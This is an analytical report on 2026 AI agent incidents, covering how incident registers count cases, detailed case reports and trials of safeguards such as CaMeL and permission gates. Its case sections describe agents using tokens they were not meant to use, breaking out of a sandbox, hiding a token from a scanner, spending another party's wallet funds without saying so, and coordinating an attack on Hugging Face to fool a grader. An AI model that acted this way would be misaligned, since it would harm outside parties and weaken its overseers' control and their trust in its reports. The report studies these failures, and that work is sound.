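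Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000, though the events are nearly the same, because the searches covered different sets of transcripts. In a commentary on the July figures, BTW Media argues that 141,006 describes the scope of a review and is not a failure rate, since the runs differed in model, configuration and opportunity. The wider search strengthens that argument. A useful rate would count only runs where the agent had an open connection, and preferably only those where it got stuck. In AISI's runs with live internet access, 10 of 122 included an unsanctioned action.

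The wider search also can't rule out further cases. Finding all four known incidents is some evidence that it works, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic was looking for cases of similar severity, so the result is little evidence of how often agents take smaller actions outside their scope. Anthropic has so far searched its own records, and METR's investigation will provide an outside check. METR's agreement gives it wide access to transcripts and to staff, who are allowed to share confidential information.

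### What gets a case into a register

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case for overreach and for deception, meaning what the agent did to hide its actions. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger of publicly reported cases kept by Manifold Security, an AI security company. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London with funding from AISI, collects cases from posts on X. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains the observatory's method, and IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives its more recent totals.

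| Register | Rule for including a case | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| METR's catalogue | The agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour | 44 by June 2026 |
| Manifold's ledger | Somebody publicly reported that an agent took a harmful action its operator did not intend | 59 by 30 October 2026 |
| Loss of Control Observatory | A post on X contains evidence that a language model scores at least 5 out of 9 for scheming or related behaviour | 1,664 in 2026, as reported on 28 August |

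These totals can't be added together or ranked, because the registers have different rules for what to include and a case may appear in more than one. The rules also don't match the definition of an unintended action. METR requires the agent to have acted deliberately, which leaves out honest mistakes. The Observatory includes lies and invented data even when the agent did nothing outside its task.

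Of METR's 44 cases, 18 came from its own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR staff chose the 18 from more than 100 solutions they had judged to be cheating, picking the ones they found most interesting in a quick review. In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both overreached and deceived someone, but this doesn't mean that overreach usually comes with deception, because cases involving deception are more likely to seem interesting.

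Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on what each company publishes, so they don't show that Anthropic's models behave worst. A company that published nothing about its agents' misbehaviour would contribute no public cases, however its models behaved.

METR also notes that no agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. Such cases are absent partly because nobody would have had anything to report if an agent had successfully erased the evidence. METR accepts that it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

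### From three million posts to 698 incidents

The Observatory's counts are the largest and most often quoted. Its software searches X for posts that mention AI along with words for misbehaviour or alarm and include an image or a link to a shared chat. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 it collected 3.4 million posts. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each for evidence of scheming, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues define as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's users or developers don't share. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more. After the researchers removed experiments and merged posts about the same event, 698 incidents remained.

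A score of 5 means that the post contains clear evidence and that scheming, or something related to it, is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. It still allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. A threshold of 6 would have reduced the total to 182.

To check the scoring, two experts scored 52 posts, and the researchers compared nine models' scores with the experts' consensus. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, the highest of the nine, which shows that it applies the scoring rules about as well as a person does. The test can't be used to estimate how many of the 895 posts were false alarms, because the researchers picked the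 52 to include examples of each behaviour, while only about one post in 200 passed in the real stream. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to just 0.2% of the posts that didn't deserve it, about 365 of the 895, or two-fifths, would be false alarms, and a test on 52 posts could easily miss an error that rare.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues took several precautions against false reports, such as telling the model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. They acknowledge that some posts may be fake or exaggerated, and that they can't reliably distinguish scheming from an agent that is bad at following instructions. They think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, which is plausible even if many of the counted cases are false. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of this year's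 cases. People are much less likely to post a screenshot on X when an agent quietly changes a hospital's booking records.

Claude also classified the calls in Anthropic's autonomy study, reviewed the transcripts in Anthropic's log search, and helped grade METR's cases. Four apparently separate sources therefore depend on Claude models, which often read transcripts from other Claude models. If Claude tends to accept one kind of excuse from an agent, all four sources could contain the same error.

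### Why a count can rise

The Observatory found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in the last month of the study, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and the number of negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use these comparisons to show that incidents grew faster than talk about them.

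The comparisons don't take account of how much people were using agents. Let $N$ be the number of runs, $u$ the share of runs in which an incident occurs, and $v$ the share of those incidents that somebody notices, posts and gets past the scoring. The count is then

$$\text{count} = N \times u \times v.$$

If the number of runs grew 2.5-fold and the share of incidents reported doubled, the count would rise fivefold with no change in how agents behave. If runs quadrupled and the share reported doubled, a 4.9-fold rise in the count would mean that incidents per run fell by 39%. Growth on this scale is plausible, since Anthropic says that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and several new agent products came out during the study. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use and changes in reporting among the possible causes of the rise.

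The share of unintended actions that users notice can also change with experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session they do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Nobody knows whether these habits together make a user more or less likely to catch an unintended action.

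According to IT之家, the Observatory counted 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. This 94% increase received wide coverage, but it is less alarming given that the Observatory had already found 319 incidents between 9 February and 12 March. Unless the scoring changed, the count fell by about half between early spring and June, then returned to about its earlier level in July.

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face also came in July. People who had just read about agents breaking into a company may have been more likely to post about their own agent's odd behaviour. The Observatory could test this by checking in its daily counts whether the rise began before or after 21 July.

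An incident monitor can record news coverage of incidents as a separate incident. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is an entry in a monitor kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the event it records is a news story about the Observatory's July count. Adding the two sources together would count that story as one more incident, on top of the hundreds already in the Observatory's count.

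A register of all kinds of AI harm is no better for measuring a trend in agent incidents. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Databases like this rely heavily on news stories, and an entry may be added months after the event. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents in their own data.

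Because incidents are disclosed late, the most recent counts in any incident series start too low and rise later. In Manifold's ledger, the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. If disclosures followed a constant daily chance with that median, only about 26% of the incidents from a given day would be public 30 days later. The real median is probably longer than 70 days, because the ledger omits incidents that companies have yet to disclose.

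### What a report must contain before anyone can judge the cause

An incident register can list an event without giving its cause. According to IT Brew, only 24% of the 59 incidents in Manifold's ledger (about 14) came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% (about 7) named the exact model and version.

An investigator needs several things to tell steering, drift and plain error apart:

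- the operator's instruction and the user's request, in their exact words
- every action and observation up to the event, including saved notes and reports from sub-agents
- the model's version and settings, and the harness it ran in
- the permissions that the agent held, and any refusals it met
- what happened outside the agent, such as whether the deleted data had a backup

The history matters most for ruling out an attacker. A screenshot of an agent deleting a folder usually shows only the last few steps, but a planted instruction could have entered the context forty steps earlier. The Observatory also accepts links to shared chats, which are longer and which users can't alter, but these come from chatbots, and the evidence about agents that run commands is mostly screenshots.

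Outsiders would also need this material to reproduce the reruns that led Anthropic to withdraw its first explanation of its own incidents. The July announcement did not provide enough information to do this, although the company has since published the transcript of the Mythos 5 case.

A report should also include how many times the agent behaved well in the same situation. In Anthropic's first incident, the model attacked the same company in four runs of one evaluation. Readers need the total number of runs to tell whether the attack was the model's normal response (four of five runs, for example) or a rare one (four of 5,000).

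### Whether the rate per run is rising

None of these sources shows that agents now take unintended actions in a larger share of their runs. The registers don't include the total number of runs, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Anthropic's study gives the share of actions that were irreversible for only one period. Its log search found too few incidents, in runs that differed too much, to show a trend.

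Anthropic staff's use of Claude Code provides the closest thing to a per-session trend. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less correction, or staff may have been watching it less closely. In either case, the decline is weak evidence about actions outside the task scope.

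Longer runs would be one reason to expect agents to act without permission more often, but the evidence for lengthening comes only from the longest runs. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds.

A company with complete session records could test whether its own agent goes outside its task scope more often than before. It would have to apply one definition of task scope to random samples from two periods, and compare runs of similar length with similar permissions. If one run in 10,000 went out of scope in the first period, the company would need about 235,000 runs from each period for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Samples of that size are feasible, since Anthropic has already had Claude classify 500,000 sessions for other purposes.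 Checking the flagged runs by hand would be harder. At such low rates, even a very accurate classifier would produce more false alarms than real cases, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the sessions in their study.

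## Case reports: how particular runs ended in unintended actions

Few incident reports contain enough detail to establish a cause, but the published records of a handful of runs from 2026 are detailed enough to trace how the agent went from its assigned task to an action nobody had authorised. We can learn from these runs how an agent can go beyond the scope of its task, but we can't estimate how often this happens, because people tend to publicise the runs that did damage. OpenAI, whose models were involved in four of the five main cases below, also decided what to release about three of them.

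### Two deleted databases

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to an account reposted on bubbles.town, it was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that its login details weren't the ones the system expected. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, when it could have stopped and reported the mismatch. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

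The agent went outside the scope of its task when it used that token, if not earlier. Someone had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete volumes, including the live one. Railway didn't ask for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume, so one command deleted the live data and the backups in nine seconds.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says the agent was working on live infrastructure, not strictly in a test environment. The two accounts may both be right, because The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* notes that the company hadn't realised the token allowed this kind of access. Staff could therefore have believed the agent was confined to staging when it wasn't. The Verge adds that the data was eventually recovered.

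In the second deletion, the agent met no obstacle. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* page summarises a July 2026 report by the software engineer Bruno Lemos. He had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to generate seed data, which are made-up records for trying out software on one's own machine. The agent ran the project's tests and then cleaned up after them, which emptied the users table and the tables that depended on it. The address the project gave for its test database was that of the live one.

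Emptying a test database after a test is ordinary work, and a person who trusted the same setting would have lost the same data. The run went out of scope only because of where the command ran. The database's summary doesn't include what the agent told Lemos afterwards.

The same page lists three more deletions of this kind:

- In July a GPT-5.6 Sol sub-agent got a path wrong during a clean-up and deleted most of the files in the investor Matt Shumer's home directory.
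- Later that month Claude Opus 5 gave a tool the address of a live database where the tool expected a disposable one, and the tool dropped all 22 tables.
- In September a Claude Code sub-agent, repairing isolated copies of a project, followed folder links back into the original and deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

All three accounts come from users, and nobody has independently verified the last. If they are accurate, each agent had a legitimate reason to run the command but ran it on the wrong target. Shumer noticed and stopped his agent, but it had already deleted a good deal. The September deletion removed more than 450 files a second, so a user watching it would have had almost no time to stop it.

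### What an agent's confession is worth

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that the agent apologised, listed the safety rules it had violated and wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". Crane called this a written confession, and many headlines repeated the word "confession".

The model wrote the confession as it writes all its output, by continuing the text in its context. By then the context presumably held the safety rules, the record of the deletion and a question from an unhappy user. Given the same text, a model that had deleted nothing could have listed the violations by comparing the record with the rules. Agents usually store no separate record of why the model chose a command, so this one had little more to consult than an outside reader of the log would have.

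The wording of the confession would also have been likely whatever the cause. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that the agent mistook the live volume for a test one and that it never considered which one it was. If the agent would confess to guessing 90% of the time in the first case and 85% in the second, the confession raises the probability of the first from 50% only to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.85} \approx 51\%.$$

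To measure how much of an agent's confession comes from reading the log, an investigator could give the log to a model that took no part in the run and ask it the same question. Finding the cause of the deletion would require rerunning the agent from just before it happened, which outsiders can rarely do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

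The agent's confession still contains claims worth checking, such as where it found the token. The Verge advises caution about the details of this case because the chatbot supplied some of them. Crane's broader diagnosis of "systemic failures" doesn't depend on the confession, because anyone with access could check the configuration and verify that the token had excessive authority and that a confirmation step was missing.

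### Publishing against the user's instruction

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. In an internal evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better way to lower the learning rate during training. The user had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. Instead, the model followed the contest's instructions to submit results to a public GitHub page.

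The sandbox, an isolated environment for running the agent's commands, blocked the submission. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then got past the block and published its results. Unlike the obstacle in PocketOS, which blocked the assigned task, the sandbox blocked an action that was already out of scope.

OpenAI says that earlier models were less persistent and gave up on the GitHub submission when they couldn't get out. They had apparently also set out to publish, so their better record came from stopping sooner, not from respecting the instruction. In the model of persistence used earlier, the probability $g$ of giving up after being blocked had fallen, so the existing failure to respect the instruction began to affect outcomes.

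It is less clear why the model gave priority to the contest's instruction. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them on this kept them aligned for longer, but it doesn't say that forgetting was the cause here. The model may also have treated following the contest's rules as part of doing the job properly. This wasn't an attack, since nobody wrote the rules to mislead an agent, but an attacker who could edit such a page might get the same result.

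OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. The information was harmless, but publishing it could not be undone.

In a second case from the same post, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked it for handling a login token, it disguised the token and carried on. It told the user in its comments that it was doing this to get around the scanner, but it had no permission to do so.

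### Spending from somebody else's account

On 26 June 2026 an OpenAI research model was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. Its task included deploying contracts (small programs that run on a blockchain) to Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Deployment requires a fee in test tokens, which have no monetary value. The task allowed the model to deploy new contracts if it couldn't find suitable existing ones. But OpenAI "supplied no funded wallet", according to the incident report quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, and gave the model no permission to spend from an account it found for itself.

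The model first tried unsuccessfully to get free test tokens from services that offer them. It then looked for accounts whose recovery phrases, which work like master passwords, were public knowledge among developers. It checked 362 addresses and found one with enough tokens. Before spending them, it wrote about whether using the funds was ethical and concluded that they were "effectively abandoned" and the network "valueless", according to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*. The run left its scope when the model signed a transaction from that account. CoinGape's *Sam Altman’s OpenAI Reveals Its AI Agent Stole Funds* reports that the model's first attempts to send the transaction failed, and that it had to find another network provider that would accept it.

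The model was roughly right that nobody would lose money, but the tokens still belonged to someone else. OpenAI concludes that the model relied on its own estimate of the harm when it should have had the owner's consent. The same reasoning would be much more costly on a network where the tokens had value, although the model might not have reasoned that way there.

The model followed a written restriction but overstepped one it had to infer, against using someone else's wallet. Qazinform's *OpenAI agent used someone else’s crypto wallet to deploy contracts* reports that the model kept the application's order button limited to connecting a wallet and switching networks, as instructed. The model's final report mentioned this limit and the successful deployment, but not whose account had paid.

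Engadget says the model hid what it did, but in the quoted part of its report, OpenAI says only that the final response "did not disclose" the source of the funds. The published reasoning shows doubt about spending the tokens, but no plan to conceal it. The model may have meant to mislead, or may have reported only on what the task had asked for. Either way, anyone relying on the final report would have thought nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, three months after it happened, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*. Qazinform adds that the company was extending its monitoring to older runs at the time.

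### Seven hundred agents and a check that did not exist

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access, but the isolation failed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. About 95% ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

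Most of the agents on the board had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. The agent that started the board had concluded that its specified flaw couldn't yield the flag, and it asked for ideas in its first message. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join.

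The agents' immediate goal then changed several times. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. Submitting them would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag. But the agents had read the paper describing the benchmark, and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the specified flaw. They set out to fool this imagined check and wanted to find out how it worked. They attacked Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and records of other runs, because they hoped it might hold the answer. Each goal served the one before it, but Hugging Face had no part in the task and attacking it did nothing for the agents' scores.

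Wijk and colleagues had language models label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. According to the labels, 97 joined to get information about the grader, 89 to get solutions or records of other runs, 25 because another agent had directly assigned them the work, and 21 to help their peers. An agent could have more than one motive, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

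Messages from other agents also weakened the agents' restraint. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in it. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first wrote that authorisation had arrived and went ahead, although no person had authorised anything. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes that the habit carried over to settings without one.

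Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn how the grader worked. One still had a very large budget left and objected that it would forfeit its chance, but ended its run after others urged it to. This was goal drift rather than overreach, because these agents had stopped trying to complete their assigned tasks.

Fortune (2026) reported soon after the attack that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works elsewhere, wanted to know whether a top-level agent had known about the hacking or whether there had been "value drift" between it and its sub-agents. The later investigation found that separate runs with separate tasks had discovered one another and that a few had begun coordinating the rest, so the drift spread between peers rather than from a top-level agent to its sub-agents.

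### Agents that declined

A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that read the board, called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another called it "clearly infrastructure hacking". Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that decided not to participate and a second that chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to.

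The agents could also be selective in their restraint. One agent asked on the board for consent to email a dataset's owner and request access. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent complied. Judging by its name on the board, the agent that objected had also found working Hugging Face logins and developed the first successful attack.

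These refusals show that the same model could choose differently when reading the same kind of messages, but they did little to protect Hugging Face. Even if each of the 533 agents had independently had a 99% chance of declining, the chance that at least one went ahead would have been $1 - 0.99^{533}$, or more than 99%. The agents shared a board, so the others could then have used whatever that one discovered.

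A refusal would have helped much more if the agent had told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched their roughly 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, another that there was no user to notify, and some raised their concerns with the board instead. Many of the leading agents stopped abruptly on 12 July, probably because something external shut them down, so they never submitted a final answer.

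The transcripts have weaknesses as evidence. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions to test ways of fooling the imagined grader. The investigators found very little reasoning about deceiving people, but they had six days on site and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the reading. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it lied. OpenAI also set the period they could study, and their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

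OpenAI's report describes a training exercise in which an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received a reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Rewarding an agent for getting past a block by a forbidden route should make it less likely to give up and more likely to try such routes.

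### A common sequence, with exceptions

| Run | What blocked the agent | What it used | Doubts it wrote before acting | What it told people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A credential mismatch | A token made for another purpose | None published | Admitted fault when asked |
| Lemos's database | Nothing | A live address listed as a test one | None published | Not described |
| NanoGPT | The sandbox | A weakness in the sandbox | None published | Not described |
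| Test network | Lack of funds | An account with a public recovery phrase | Asked whether it was ethical | Reported success, not the source of the funds |
| Hugging Face | An impossible task | Exposed logins and other agents' discoveries | Many wrote that it was out of scope | Alerted nobody |

In the PocketOS, test-network and Hugging Face cases, the agent couldn't finish its task with the means it had been given. It looked for other means and found access that was not intended for the task but had not been blocked. In each case, stopping to ask would have prevented the harm.

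The news agency Anadolu reports that an Australian man used an agent to get a place in a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent exploited the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list.

The pattern may be weaker than these cases suggest, because an agent that meets a block and asks for help doesn't make the news. It also has clear exceptions. The NanoGPT run left its scope before it met any obstacle, and Lemos's agent never met one. The Irregular exercise described earlier, in which an invented company shared its name with a real website, had no block either. OpenAI says that the instructions had told the models they had no internet access, which was false. A safeguard that monitors what agents do after being blocked would miss the start of all three departures.

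### Mistakes and knowing violations

Lemos's agent and the test-network agent both acted outside their scope, but only the second had written down a reason to hesitate. One way to separate such cases is to ask whether the agent would have stopped if told plainly whose property it was about to use. Lemos's agent probably would have, since nothing suggests that its goal was to empty a live database. The test-network agent already had information that the account wasn't its own.

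The PocketOS case seems to involve both. Taking a token from an unrelated file looks like overreach, while deleting the live volume may have been a mistake about which volume it was. To settle this, an investigator would need what the agent wrote before the deletion. Reasoning written before an action is better evidence than a confession because it was in the context when the model acted and could have influenced the action. It still isn't conclusive, since a model can write a justification for something it was going to do anyway. In Anthropic's reruns, clearer evidence that a target was real hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour, which shows how misleading a stated reason can be.

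The question has to be about permission specifically, because the Hugging Face attack also depended on a factual mistake. If the agents had known that the grader checked only the flag, most would presumably have submitted their calculated flags, cheating on the benchmark without harming anyone outside it. Knowing this would have removed their reason to attack, but it would not have made them respect limits any more, and the next impossible task could have given them another reason.

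### The dispute over "rogue" agents

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that incidents like these illustrate an alignment problem, in which a system achieves its objective in a way its operator didn't intend. He warned against treating each one as evidence of "rogue AI". He said the science-fiction scenario, in which AI rapidly becomes more intelligent until people can't control it, "does not seem to be a scenario that has come to pass". He also distrusts how companies present their own incidents, because impressive stories attract investment and may lead to regulation that gives the largest developers a central role.

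Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Anadolu that the growing number of cases makes them hard to dismiss as publicity stunts. By then, similar behaviour had appeared in AISI's tests, and METR had catalogued dozens of incidents. Schneier said the agents "are not trying to be malicious" and compared them to a genie that grants a wish in a way the person didn't want.

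Despite the word "rogue", neither of the two attributes malice to the agents. They differ mainly over how far to trust the companies and how much the incidents matter. Schneier has the better case on whether the events happened. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI admitted its part, and the PocketOS and Lemos reports came from customers. OpenAI's account is also embarrassing in places. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that staff traced suspicious activity to agents using a message board on 27 June and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company.

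Thickstun's warning applies better to how people describe the events. Words like "swarm" and "collective" came from the agents themselves, and Wijk and colleagues caution that the AI they used for analysis may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was. Companies may also have reasons to play down an incident. OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but more than a fifth of the benchmark's tasks had never been solved, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers later found that OpenAI agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months.

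People closer to the evidence disagree as well. Speaking only for herself on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the three investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". A commenter suggests more simply that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the grader were useful ways to do that. This explanation fits most of the motives the investigators recorded, but it fits less well with the agents that sacrificed their own runs. Schneier's comparison to a genie also fits those agents less well, because a genie does grant the wish.

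These cases provide little support for calling the agents "rogue" in the sense of pursuing an independent aim against human control. The agents were mostly working toward a passing score, a finished deployment or a published result, and rarely wrote about evading people. But the test-network agent and many of the Hugging Face agents were rogue in the sense of knowingly going beyond what the operator allowed. They wrote in their reasoning that they were exceeding their permissions before they acted.

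## Trials of safeguards: what reduces unintended actions, and at what cost

The agent that spent someone else's test tokens did so even after its reasoning had included the question of whether this was ethical. Some safeguards don't depend on the agent's own restraint. They can act before the agent reads anything an outsider wrote, at each action, across the whole run, or after something has gone wrong. Developers can also try to train the model to show better restraint. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards quite thoroughly against attackers. There is less evidence on how they affect overreach, and most of it comes from companies testing their own products.

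### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, the plan is a program that the harness executes line by line. A planner model writes the program and sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions. A separate reader model handles files, emails and web pages but has no tools.

Suppose a user writes, "Find the notes from Tuesday's planning meeting and email a summary to Julie." The planner might produce this:

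```
notes   = find_file("planning meeting, Tuesday")
summary = reader("Summarise these notes.", notes)
address = contacts("Julie")
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

The harness runs these lines, and the planner never receives the notes. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes to send a copy to an outside address, the reader may repeat it in the summary, but it can't add a line to the program. The program has one `send_email` line, and the planner set Julie as the recipient before the reader opened the notes. In an ordinary loop, the planted instruction would be in the context when the model chose its next action.

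The values that pass through the program need separate protection. If the user had asked to send the summary to whoever chaired the meeting, the address would have to come from the notes, where an attacker might have changed it. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from, and the harness can enforce rules such as never emailing private files to an address taken from an untrusted document. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what this blocks. However, somebody has to write the rules, and the rules don't ensure that the summary is true.

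A fixed program also handles unexpected input badly. Suppose the file contains only a line saying the notes are now in a shared folder. An ordinary agent would open the folder, but this program would summarise that line and email the summary to Julie. It could handle this case only if the planner had written a branch for it in advance.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured both CaMeL's protection and its drawbacks in teams where one agent delegates work to others. Five models each faced 949 injection cases, with no rules about where values came from, so the results show the effect of the fixed plan alone. CaMeL reduced average attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for nearly all of that drop, because even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. For the strongest models, CaMeL's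 guarantee that outside text can't add a step to the program is a better reason to use it than the measured drop.

That guarantee covers only a single agent. All the remaining successful attacks occurred where one agent's output became part of another agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a version that keeps instructions and data separate when agents communicate, and no attack succeeded against it.

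On 112 industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks with no attacker, CaMeL lowered agents' completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The version for teams lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. This safeguard against steering can also introduce errors. In some other runs, a sub-agent that couldn't get data for the requested machine or dates returned data for nearby ones, and the program carried on as if they matched.

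Whether CaMeL is worth using depends on how often attacks arrive. If one task in 1,000 contained an attack, then on these averages, for every 8,000 tasks, CaMeL would prevent about one hijacking and leave about 1,700 more tasks unfinished. This comparison is rough because the two averages come from different benchmarks, but it suggests that CaMeL is better suited to an agent that can move money than to one that drafts replies.

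Fixed plans are harder to write for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the planner has to anticipate what might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that these plans, written as programs, averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of each program consisted of fallbacks that never ran. The design kept up to 57% of a frontier agent's performance with five attempts at each task but 28% with one, and an agent working in somebody's live accounts usually gets only one. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Untrusted content can still influence which of the planned branches runs.

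Some newer designs check the agent's actions against the plan. *PlanGuard* (2026) uses an isolated planner to list the expected actions from the user's request alone. It then compares each real action with the list and allows departures that show no malicious intent. *ActGuard* (2026) predicts only which tools the agent will plausibly need at the next step, since later steps depend on results that don't exist yet. Either design could let the agent open the shared folder, but both lose CaMeL's guarantee because they rely on a judgement about whether a departure is legitimate.

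None of these trials measured overreach. A fixed plan should prevent some of it, since an agent can't search for another token if its program has no such step. But the planner writes the program, so if it treats a database reset as a sensible fallback, the harness will carry out the reset.

### Narrower permissions and actions that can be undone

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, which shrinks the permitted actions $P$ toward the task scope $S$. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the independent researcher Dhuri (2026) compared this kind of enforced limit with a written one. The written limit was a 278-word rules file in the project folder, and the enforced limit was a gate, a simple model-free filter that blocked forbidden requests to a simulated service.

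Dhuri tested three coding agents in situations such as an expired credential stored beside a token with far too much access. With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a limit in 5 of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked every one of these attempts. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Because of a scripting mistake, most of the tests never ran the rules file without the gate, so Dhuri couldn't establish whether the file changes what agents attempt.

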